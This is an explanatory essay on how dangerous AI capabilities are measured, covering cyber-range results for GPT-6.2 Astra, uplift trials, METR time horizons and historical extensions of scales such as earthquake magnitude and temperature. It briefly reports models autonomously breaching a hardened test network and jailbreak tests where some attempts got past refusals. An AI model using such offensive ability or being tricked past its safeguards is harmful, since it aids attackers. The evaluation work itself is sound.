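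Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run should not be counted as a failure, because *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the interruption to an unrelated infrastructure problem.

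AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Results on the network went straight from GPT-5.6 Sol always failing to both newer Astra models always passing. The success rate can no longer separate the two Astra models, although their time and cost still do. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts leave some doubt about reliability, because a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would achieve this in about one in 20 sets of 12 attempts.

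The test conditions matter when applying the result to real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start, both of which made its task easier. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests in the public version. That was the right choice for measuring ability, but it means the success rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

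Even with these reservations, nobody can now cite an inability to break into a hardened network alone as a reason to place the Astra models below the Critical level. Passing is also evidence of danger, because few harmless models could pass such a demanding test. The test is therefore closer to the first row of the table of invented pass rates than to the second. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, though a simulation without defenders cannot prove that the models would succeed against many well-protected real systems.

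Other testers still have tasks that the models fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a testing company that works with several AI developers, reports results on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Its failure on the Elite challenges would rule out the Critical level only if that level required similarly advanced skills. OpenAI rated Astra Critical despite that failure. A test can therefore include challenges that a model fails and still be useless for ruling out a particular threshold.

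Most public tests have even less room. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100% on another, ExploitBench.

### Top scores and ordinary work

Passing difficult tests doesn't mean a model can do a whole job well. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 99% on a benchmark of simulated technical support for telecoms customers. On another benchmark, made from 335 software failures in real business systems, the model fully identified the cause of only 35%, and it did no better on the telecoms failures than on the rest.

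The employees in Anthropic's survey also saw a gap between what the model could do and what a job requires. In comments Mowshowitz quotes, several thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for an entry-level researcher's work, and it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some guidance. But it lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and had trouble managing week-long tasks by itself. Even so, the employees' median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

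These are the impressions of 16 people at one company about a model from February 2026, so they may not hold for its successors.

These shortcomings are reassuring about some thresholds but not others. A model has to be reliable and choose sensible questions to replace a research team, so the weaknesses that the staff described are evidence against Opus 4.6 being able to do so. But an attacker may need only one success. Someone who ran the version of Mythos Preview that failed in seven runs out of ten would expect three successful attacks on that network from ten runs.

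Even in research, a model may be dangerous before it can completely replace anyone. METR points out that AI could greatly speed up progress by writing code, running experiments and analysing results while people chose the direction. A model that is bad at choosing research questions might still be able to do that work.

### What can take the place of a rule-out test

#### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people who use a model with people who don't. It measures the help directly, so it comes closer to what thresholds about helping novices describe. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference in the likelihood of success is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for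 example, 54% of the group with a model would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

A written protocol is only one of the things an attacker needs. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. That counts against a large effect, but it can't exclude a moderate one if few people finish. With groups of about 76, a doubling from four successes to eight would not be statistically significant.

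Uplift trials also take months, and the company may have released a stronger model by the time one ends. Finding no uplift from the older model is then weak evidence about the newer one, though finding uplift would still be a warning. The trials are therefore better at detecting danger early than at showing that the newest model is safe.

#### Surveys and outside assessors

A company could make expert surveys more useful with little effort. METR recommends asking more people, wording the questions neutrally and reporting how much experience each respondent has had with the model. It also suggests offering an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%. That would fill the gap between "unlikely" and "ruled out", but people would still have difficulty judging how AI affects their own work. METR, which has run controlled trials on that subject, doubts that such judgements are well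 calibrated.

Outside assessors can catch mistakes that a company misses or would prefer not to publicise. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that the reported 0 out of 16 included someone who had never directly answered, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report. But METR sent Anthropic its final review on 27 April, more than eleven weeks after the model's release, and Anthropic could veto publication. Assessors who work before release get little time. AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6 to run separate tests of its behaviour.

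#### Acting as if the line were crossed

A company can also apply the next level of safeguards without waiting for proof, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This is the most dependable substitute, because an inconclusive test then leads to more protection. However, safeguards can delay a release or block legitimate work, such as a security researcher's attempt to find flaws before criminals do.

Once a model passes the test, its developer also has to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Although real attempts are not independent, the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs its other safeguards,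 account monitoring and restrictions on high-risk users.

#### How long rule-out tests may last

In early 2026 a METR researcher, giving a personal opinion, predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. The prediction already looks right for cyberattacks on hardened networks, where a test took five months to build and the first Astra model to take it passed. It is less certain for biology, where practical laboratory work still limits what people can do with a model's help. For automated research, most of Anthropic's own tests could no longer show by February 2026 that a model was below the company's entry-level threshold, although its staff still saw clear weaknesses in Opus 4.6.

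New tests could postpone the problem, but only while models are still below the threshold. Once a model can do what the threshold describes, an accurate test can no longer rule out that capability. A company that then looks for a harder test may be seeking reassurance that is no longer justified.

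## How other sciences extended a scale past its top

After a model crosses a threshold, a harder test can still show how far above it the model is, as long as the old and new results belong on the same scale. People who measure eyesight, earthquakes, heat, storms and children's learning have all had results beyond the end of a scale. Some of their extensions worked very well, but others produced precise-looking numbers that meant little.

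### Acuity: the same letters from farther away

An eye chart that ends at 6/5 can't measure sharper vision because it has no smaller letters. Adding a row solves the problem only if nothing but the letter size differs from the row above. Many older charts have a single large letter at the top and eight or more at the bottom, packed closely together. Close neighbours make a letter harder to recognise, so a person may fail on a low row partly because of the crowding.

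*New design principles for visual acuity letter charts* (Bailey and Lovie, 1976) proposed equally legible letters, the same number of letters in every row and uniform spacing, so that each row is a smaller version of the row above. *Applying new design principles to the construction of an illiterate E chart* (Taylor, 1978) used the same principles for a chart for people who can't read letters.

With a chart like this, an examiner can test finer vision without printing smaller letters. Doubling the viewing distance halves the angle each letter spans, which lowers every row by 0.30 logMAR. Suppose a patient at 6 metres reads every row of a chart that ends at 6/6, but at 12 metres reads only down to the row marked 0.2. The patient's score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 logMAR, or about 6/4.8, which is finer than the chart can measure at 6 metres.

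Old results keep their values, and results from the two distances can be checked against each other. A patient with an acuity of 0.1 should read to the row marked 0.1 from 6 metres and to the row marked 0.4 from 12. Bailey and Lovie recommended testing at unusual distances to validate scores and to catch people who pretend to see badly. The spacing of the cones in the retina gives a separate prediction of where on the scale letter reading should stop.

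### Earthquakes: from wave height to the size of the rupture

The older earthquake magnitude scales are based on the height of the waves that a seismograph records, and they have no defined maximum. But Hanks and Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, pointed out that reported values stopped at about 7 on the local scale, which uses waves with a period of about one second, and at about 8.3 on the surface-wave scale, which uses waves with a longer period.

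Kanamori explained in *The energy release in great earthquakes* that a magnitude saturates once the rupture is longer than the waves used to measure it, which are usually 5 to 50 kilometres long. A rupture of 500 kilometres behaves more like a series of smaller ones. The shaking lasts longer and reaches more places, but the measured waves hardly get any higher.

The replacement starts from the seismic moment, M₀, which is the area of fault that slipped, multiplied by the average distance it slipped and by the stiffness of the rock. The moment keeps growing as long as the rupture does. To turn it into a magnitude, Kanamori used a relation that seismologists already had between surface-wave magnitude and energy in ergs:

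log E = 1.5M + 11.8

He estimated the energy separately, as M₀ divided by 20,000, with M₀ in dyne-centimetres. The logarithm of 20,000 is 4.3, so substituting gives log M₀ = 1.5M + 16.1. Solving for M gives the formula that Hanks and Kanamori published:

M = ⅔ log M₀ − 10.7

The constants keep magnitudes on the new scale close to the old ones. Other researchers had compared moments with magnitudes directly and found almost the same linear relation, for surface-wave magnitudes from 5 to 7½ and for local magnitudes from 3 to 7. An earthquake of magnitude 6 therefore stayed at about 6. Hanks and Boore say that, ideally, the coefficients of any moment scale should not differ much from those of the magnitude a region already uses.

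Above the overlap, the two kinds of magnitude diverge. Abe and Kanamori, in *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1953 to 1977*, gave the Chilean earthquake of 1960 a surface-wave magnitude of 8.5, the largest of the period. Its moment was about 2 × 10³⁰, so its moment magnitude is ⅔ × 30.3 − 10.7, or 9.5.

| Earthquake | Surface-wave magnitude | Seismic moment (dyne-cm) | Moment magnitude |
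|---|---|---|---|
| Kern County, California, 1952 | 7.7 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 |
| San Francisco, 1906 | 8¼ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 |
| Chile, 1960 | 8.5 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 9.5 |

The surface-wave scale puts the Chile earthquake only a quarter of a unit above the San Francisco earthquake, which would normally mean a seismic moment about 2.4 times as large, but the moment was actually about 500 times as large.

The conversion is rough for any single earthquake. Saturation makes old readings too low, so saturation can't explain why the San Francisco earthquake's magnitude fell by half a unit. But researchers can estimate an earthquake's moment without a seismograph. For the Fort Tejon earthquake of 1857, a study of how far the San Andreas fault had moved gave a magnitude of 7.8 to 7.9, and a separate estimate gave 7.9.

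The old scales are still useful alongside the new one. The Point Mugu earthquake of 1973 had a local magnitude of 5.9 but a moment magnitude of 5.3, because it produced unusually strong one-second waves for its size. An engineer interested in that kind of shaking would learn more from the local magnitude.

### Temperature: fixed points, clay and an ideal engine

Early thermometers relied on conventional reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, closely follows the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of how scientists justified and extended such scales. The reference points were less fixed than they seemed. The notes report that Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found water boiling at 101.2°C in 1812, and that François Marcet later heated it past 105°C in glass vessels that had held sulphuric acid.

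The usual thermometer could not measure every temperature beyond these points, because its mercury freezes at about −39°C and boils at about 357°C. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F. The mercury had frozen and shrunk, so the thermometer still gave a reading, but it no longer showed the air temperature. An instrument used outside its range can therefore give false readings without any sign of a ceiling.

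At the hot end of the temperature scale, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood used the shrinkage of clay as it bakes to measure the heat of kilns in 1782. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes how an unheated piece of clay fitted the widest gap of a brass gauge, at the zero mark. A baked piece slid further along, and its position gave the heat.

Wedgwood linked his degrees to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower heats and with clay at higher ones. He put his zero at 1,077°F and made each of his degrees equal to 130°F. His zero was a red heat just visible in daylight, and his figure for it was close to the modern one of about 1,036°F. But his degrees were far too large. By his conversion, cast iron melted at 130 Wedgwood degrees, or 17,977°F, while the modern figure is about 2,100 to 2,190°F.

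His conversion assumed that silver expands and clay shrinks at a constant rate as temperature rises. His clay also couldn't reliably rank metals by melting point. It placed copper slightly below silver, although copper melts at a temperature more than 200°F higher.

Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* reports that Wedgwood's system was at first the only one scientists had, and that serious doubts emerged only after his death in 1795. His rivals measured furnace heat by melting ice, by timing how fast hot objects cooled, or by watching platinum or air expand. Their figures for cast iron ranged from 1,601 to 3,479°F, all far below Wedgwood's 17,977°F. Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

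In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. Air was therefore the better choice, but this agreement did not prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature, and Regnault's comparisons went only to about 340°C.

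William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition that didn't depend on any material. He and James Joule stated it in 1854 in terms of a perfectly reversible engine, which takes in heat at one temperature and gives some of it out at a lower one:

T(hot) / T(cold) = Q(in) / Q(out)

If a perfect engine took in 1,000 joules of heat from a furnace and gave out 300 to a room at 300 kelvin, the furnace would be at 1,000 kelvin. Nobody can build one, but an ideal gas thermometer would give the same temperature ratios, and real gases come close to the ideal when they are thin. Physicists could therefore correct the thermometers they had. They also kept the size of the Celsius degree, so a rise of ten degrees meant the same as before. The thermodynamic scale starts at absolute zero, a true limit, and has no built-in top.

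### Hurricanes: whether to add a Category 6

The Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes by their highest sustained wind speed. Category 5 starts at 70 metres per second, or 157 miles per hour, and has no upper limit. It therefore includes both a storm at 157 miles per hour and Hurricane Patricia, which reached 215 miles per hour in 2015. Because wind pressure rises with the square of speed, Patricia's wind exerted almost twice the pressure of the weaker storm's.

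Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, worked out which storms would fall in a sixth category if Category 5 ended at 86 metres per second. Of the 197 storms that reached Category 5 between 1980 and 2021, five would have been in Category 6, all in the last nine years of that period. Eight Pacific storms from 1955 to 1966 also seem to qualify, but wind estimates made before 1973 were too high, and none of the eight qualifies after correction. Such storms therefore appear to be new, which the uncorrected records would not have shown.

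Wehner and Kossin wanted to draw attention to the growing risk from the strongest winds as the climate warms. They wrote that their results were "not meant to propose changes" to the scale, though people often call their work a proposal.

Michael Brennan, the director of the US National Hurricane Center, replied in Eos' *We've Already Seen Category 6 Hurricanes* that Category 5 already stands for catastrophic wind damage, so the need for another category wasn't clear. Chris Davis, an atmospheric scientist, had raised a more practical objection to Michigan Public (2018), asking what anyone would do to prepare for Category 6 that they wouldn't do for Category 5. The official descriptions of Categories 4 and 5 already differ little. Scientific American's *Is It Time to Classify Hurricanes as Category 6?* (2025) notes that both use the word "catastrophic" and warn that most of the area will be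 uninhabitable for weeks or months. It also quotes a scientist who worries that adding a higher category would make people take the lower ones less seriously.

Wehner told Good Morning America that the hurricane center's response was "completely appropriate". For a family deciding whether to leave, Davis's objection seems right. Engineers and climate researchers need to distinguish Patricia from weaker Category 5 storms, but they can already use wind speed, which has no top category, so a sixth category would add a label without making any new measurement possible. It might still make the public more aware of climate risk, but Kossin said that answering this question required social scientists, emergency managers and others.

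Wind is also a poor guide to the overall danger. Wehner and Kossin cite a study in which wind directly caused only 8% of US deaths from these storms, compared with 49% from storm surge and 27% from flooding after heavy rain. WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026) describes a different scale that also goes up to 6 but counts water as well as wind. A study found that it helped people understand the risks and decide whether to evacuate. This scale may well be a better warning system, but it doesn't measure wind alone, so a Category 6 storm on it need not have stronger winds than a Category 5.

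### Ability tests: rare scores and different school years

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. The average is set at 100, and 15 points are one standard deviation. On a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 scores 160 or higher. The norm sample for the fourth edition of the Wechsler test for children had 2,200 children, so it was unlikely to include even one who would score that high.

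In 2008 the publisher of the WISC-IV, an IQ test for children, issued extended norms that raised the highest possible overall score from 160 to 210. The new tables gave credit for correct answers that the old tables had ignored once a child reached the maximum, so they may help to rank very able children. But only about one person in nine trillion would score 210, and far fewer people than that have ever lived, so an IQ point at that level can't mean what it means near 100.

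Schools have a related problem, because children of 8 and 13 need different tests. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, describes vertical scaling as a way to put tests for several school years on one scale and so express growth as an amount. Test designers often link the tests by giving some of the same questions to neighbouring years.

The choice of shared questions can change how much growth linked tests show. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, linked mathematics tests for US grades 3 to 7. Growth looked much larger when the shared questions came from the higher grade than when they came from the lower one, probably because children do far better on a topic once they have had lessons in it. The higher-grade questions also seemed less comparable across grades.

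In theory, even the choice of unit can decide whether learning slows down or speeds up. The item response curve with a = 1 gives the chance of a correct answer as A / (A + B), where A = e^θ, B = e^b, θ is ability and b is difficulty. The example below shows an invented child's ability on both scales, θ and A.

| School year | θ | Gain | A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 1.0 | |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
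| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

The gains shrink on one scale and grow on the other. Both scales predict the same answers to every question, so no amount of test data could show which is right.

Actual tests mostly show growth slowing. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared tests from 16 US states. Average growth in reading fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8, and growth in mathematics fell from 0.53 to 0.33. But growth varied widely between states, ranging from 0.06 to 0.84 standard deviations in mathematics between grades 5 and 6. The test features that the researchers could identify explained little of this variation.

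In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs reports on eight scales built with different methods. The methods stretched or compressed growth, but growth slowed on all eight scales. This is good evidence that the slowdown doesn't depend on the choices that varied. However, all eight scales came from item response models, which normally use a unit like θ, so the slowdown could still come from the unit. Researchers who combine many AI benchmarks into one index face the same problem.

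### What a sound extension needs

Chang suggests two criteria for extending a measurement. The new results should conform to whatever the concept already means in the new range, and they should agree with the old standard wherever both apply. These criteria are good but not sufficient. According to the NYU notes, Wedgwood's silver bridge satisfied both, yet his figure for cast iron was still more than 15,000°F too high. The five cases suggest that an extended scale should measure the same quantity, keep the meaning of its unit, overlap with the old scale, have an independent check at the new end, and add distinctions that have a use.

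| Extension | Same quantity? | Does the unit keep its meaning? | Overlap | Check at the new end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acuity below 0 logMAR | Yes | Yes | Most rows, at two distances | Spacing of the cones |
| Moment magnitude | Closely related | Yes, by choice of constants | Magnitudes from about 3 to 7½ | Movement along faults |
| Wedgwood's clay | Yes, in intention | No | Through silver | Rival methods disagreed with it |
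| Thermodynamic temperature | Yes | Yes | Gas thermometers | Other kinds of thermometer |
| Category 6 | Yes, wind speed | Unclear, since damage is already "catastrophic" | All lower categories | Wind measurements |
| IQ scores above 160 | Doubtful | No | Scores below the old maximum | None from the norm sample |
| Tests across school years | Doubtful | Depends on the method | Shared questions | Little |

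It can be hard to say whether a new instrument measures the same quantity as the old one. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that, strictly speaking, each way of measuring defines its own concept, so length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are different things. On that view, no new instrument could extend an old scale. Chang answers that measurement is only part of what a concept means, and that people already had good reason to think a kiln's heat was the same property as the warmth of a room.

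Moment magnitude is easier to defend than a school test scale that spans several grades, because physics explains why wave height follows the size of a rupture only up to a point. School tests have no equivalent theory. Schafer, in *Growth Scales*, notes that skills with the same label can be quite different in lower and higher grades. Briggs and Peck (2015) argue that designers of a vertical scale first need a coherent idea of what is growing.

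An overlap should cover a range, because agreement at a single point doesn't show whether the unit is right. Wedgwood's zero was only about 40°F too high. If he had been able to compare clay and mercury directly over several hundred degrees, he might have noticed that his degrees were too large. Even a wide overlap can't show that the pattern continues beyond it, so an extended scale also needs to be checked at its new end.

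Claude Pouillet checked the cold end of the temperature scale in 1837. He compared a thermocouple, which relies on electricity, with an air thermometer, then used the thermocouple to measure the freezing point of mercury. It gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The modern figure is about −39°C, so the methods shared a small error, but they could not all have been as wrong as Gmelin's frozen thermometer. The check was useful because electric current, air and alcohol respond to cold in different ways.

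People may not adopt an extension of a scale, even an accurate one, if they have no use for it. In 1868 the American eye doctor John Green published a chart in which letter size changed by the same ratio from each row to the next and spacing was proportional to letter size. It had nearly every feature of today's standard chart, but his profession largely ignored it. Colenbrander thinks that charts of this kind were adopted a century later partly because specialists who helped people with very poor sight needed accurate measurements over a wide range.

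## Extending an AI scale with longer tasks

Each harder row on an eye chart has letters that are smaller by a known amount. AI tasks have no natural size, so METR measures them by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, but the supply of tasks can still run out, as it did in 2026.

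### From timed people to a number of hours

METR uses mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

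The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR draws an S-shaped curve through the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

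The results below are invented. Two models attempt ten tasks of each length, once each.

| Human time | Model A solves | Curve for A | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 81% | 10 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% | 10 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% | 9 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% | 8 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 19% | 7 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 10% | 6 |

The best-fitting curve for model A has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a β of about 1.06. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which A should succeed four times out of five, is 32 minutes.

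Model B still solves more than half of the longest tasks, so its curve reaches 50% at about 18 hours, where there are no tasks. If B had solved one more of the 16-hour tasks, that estimate would have been 24 hours. The same change would have raised model A's estimate only from 2 hours to about 2 hours 11 minutes.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time a model can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

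The human time for a task is a norm that depends on whom METR hired to do it. The people it timed had never seen the task before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Version 1.1 and its overlap with the old scale

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measure. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had successfully timed people on only five of those 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, and relied on estimates for the rest.

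METR took 14 models it had already measured on the old version and tested them on the new one. This overlap makes it possible to check the extended scale against the original.

| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.0 | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

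These four models stayed in the same order, but the ratios between their horizons changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old version and 59 times on the new one, or nearly six doublings instead of four. Adding a bottom row to an eye chart would not change readings on the upper rows, but METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, so new or altered tasks can also change the estimated horizons of old models.

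The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity. Progress since 2023 also appeared faster on the new version, with the longest horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at about seven months.

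As METR intended, the long tasks added in version 1.1 reduced the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the tasks

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next month. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative, but also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the model.

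The lower end of that interval equals the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval alone is consistent with no improvement. METR staff have replied that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which are the same for all the models. If the tasks happen to be too easy, every model's horizon is overestimated, and the comparison between two models is less affected than either estimate.

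A research note that METR published in March shows how far reasonable decisions by the analyst could move the result for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | about 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |

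Giving Opus 4.6 credit for more successes lowered its 50% horizon because the fitted curve became steeper. The model had occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy for it. Such failures are almost impossible under a steep curve, so the earlier fit was flatter and crossed 50% at a longer task length. With those failures removed, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

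The public tasks mattered because Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on a handful of them, all about machine learning research. It succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the fall to about seven hours mostly reflects the influence of a few tasks.

Errors in the human times bias the top of the scale. METR calculated that about 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of its estimates come within a factor of four. Tasks whose times are overstated are more likely to end up among the longest in the set. A task listed at 24 hours may really take 12, and a model that solves it then gets too much credit.

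Every change in the table shortens the horizon, so 12 hours was probably too high. METR had already corrected a mistake in its fitting method that overstated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. It argues that reasonable alternative methods mostly give results within the published interval, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Only five tasks in the set were that long. METR also added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This is equivalent to an examiner writing "−0.08 or better" when someone reads the whole chart.

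### The update of November 2026

METR extended the scale again on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

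Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the longest tasks they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original study's seven-month doubling time.

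The new figures fit reasonably well with the old ones. Going from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This is only a rough check, since the 12-hour estimate had a wide interval and came from a different set of tasks.

A label of "one week" also needs some caution when nobody has been timed doing the task. If METR's estimates for the added tasks are about as accurate as its earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors, but not an error common to all of them, such as a habit of overestimating how long big projects take.

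#### Work that needs judgement

The models did worse on tasks that a program can't mark. In one task, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers scored the results. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Part of the reason may be how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where software can check success quickly, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

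METR had seen a similar gap in earlier work, where AI systems did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked specific requirements. Code that passes its tests may still be badly organised or hard for colleagues to use.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger complaint, based on data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated from a capabilities index, so the comparison does not test METR's direct measurements, but the gap is evidence against using "one week" as a forecast for ordinary research work.

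METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Anyone reporting a horizon of a week therefore needs to describe the tasks, just as anyone claiming that an AI is "better than doctors" needs to describe the doctors.

### Whether every doubling is an equal step

On METR's graph, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether the two rises are equally hard for AI. The study used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. It estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans.

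METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. The step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

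The spline also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. METR had tried splines before without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model and had too little data for each. Most of the improvement was for models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, while the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

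So the criticism matters little for the recent horizons up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The criticism is more serious for longer tasks, because they see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue there, and data from shorter tasks cannot show whether it does.

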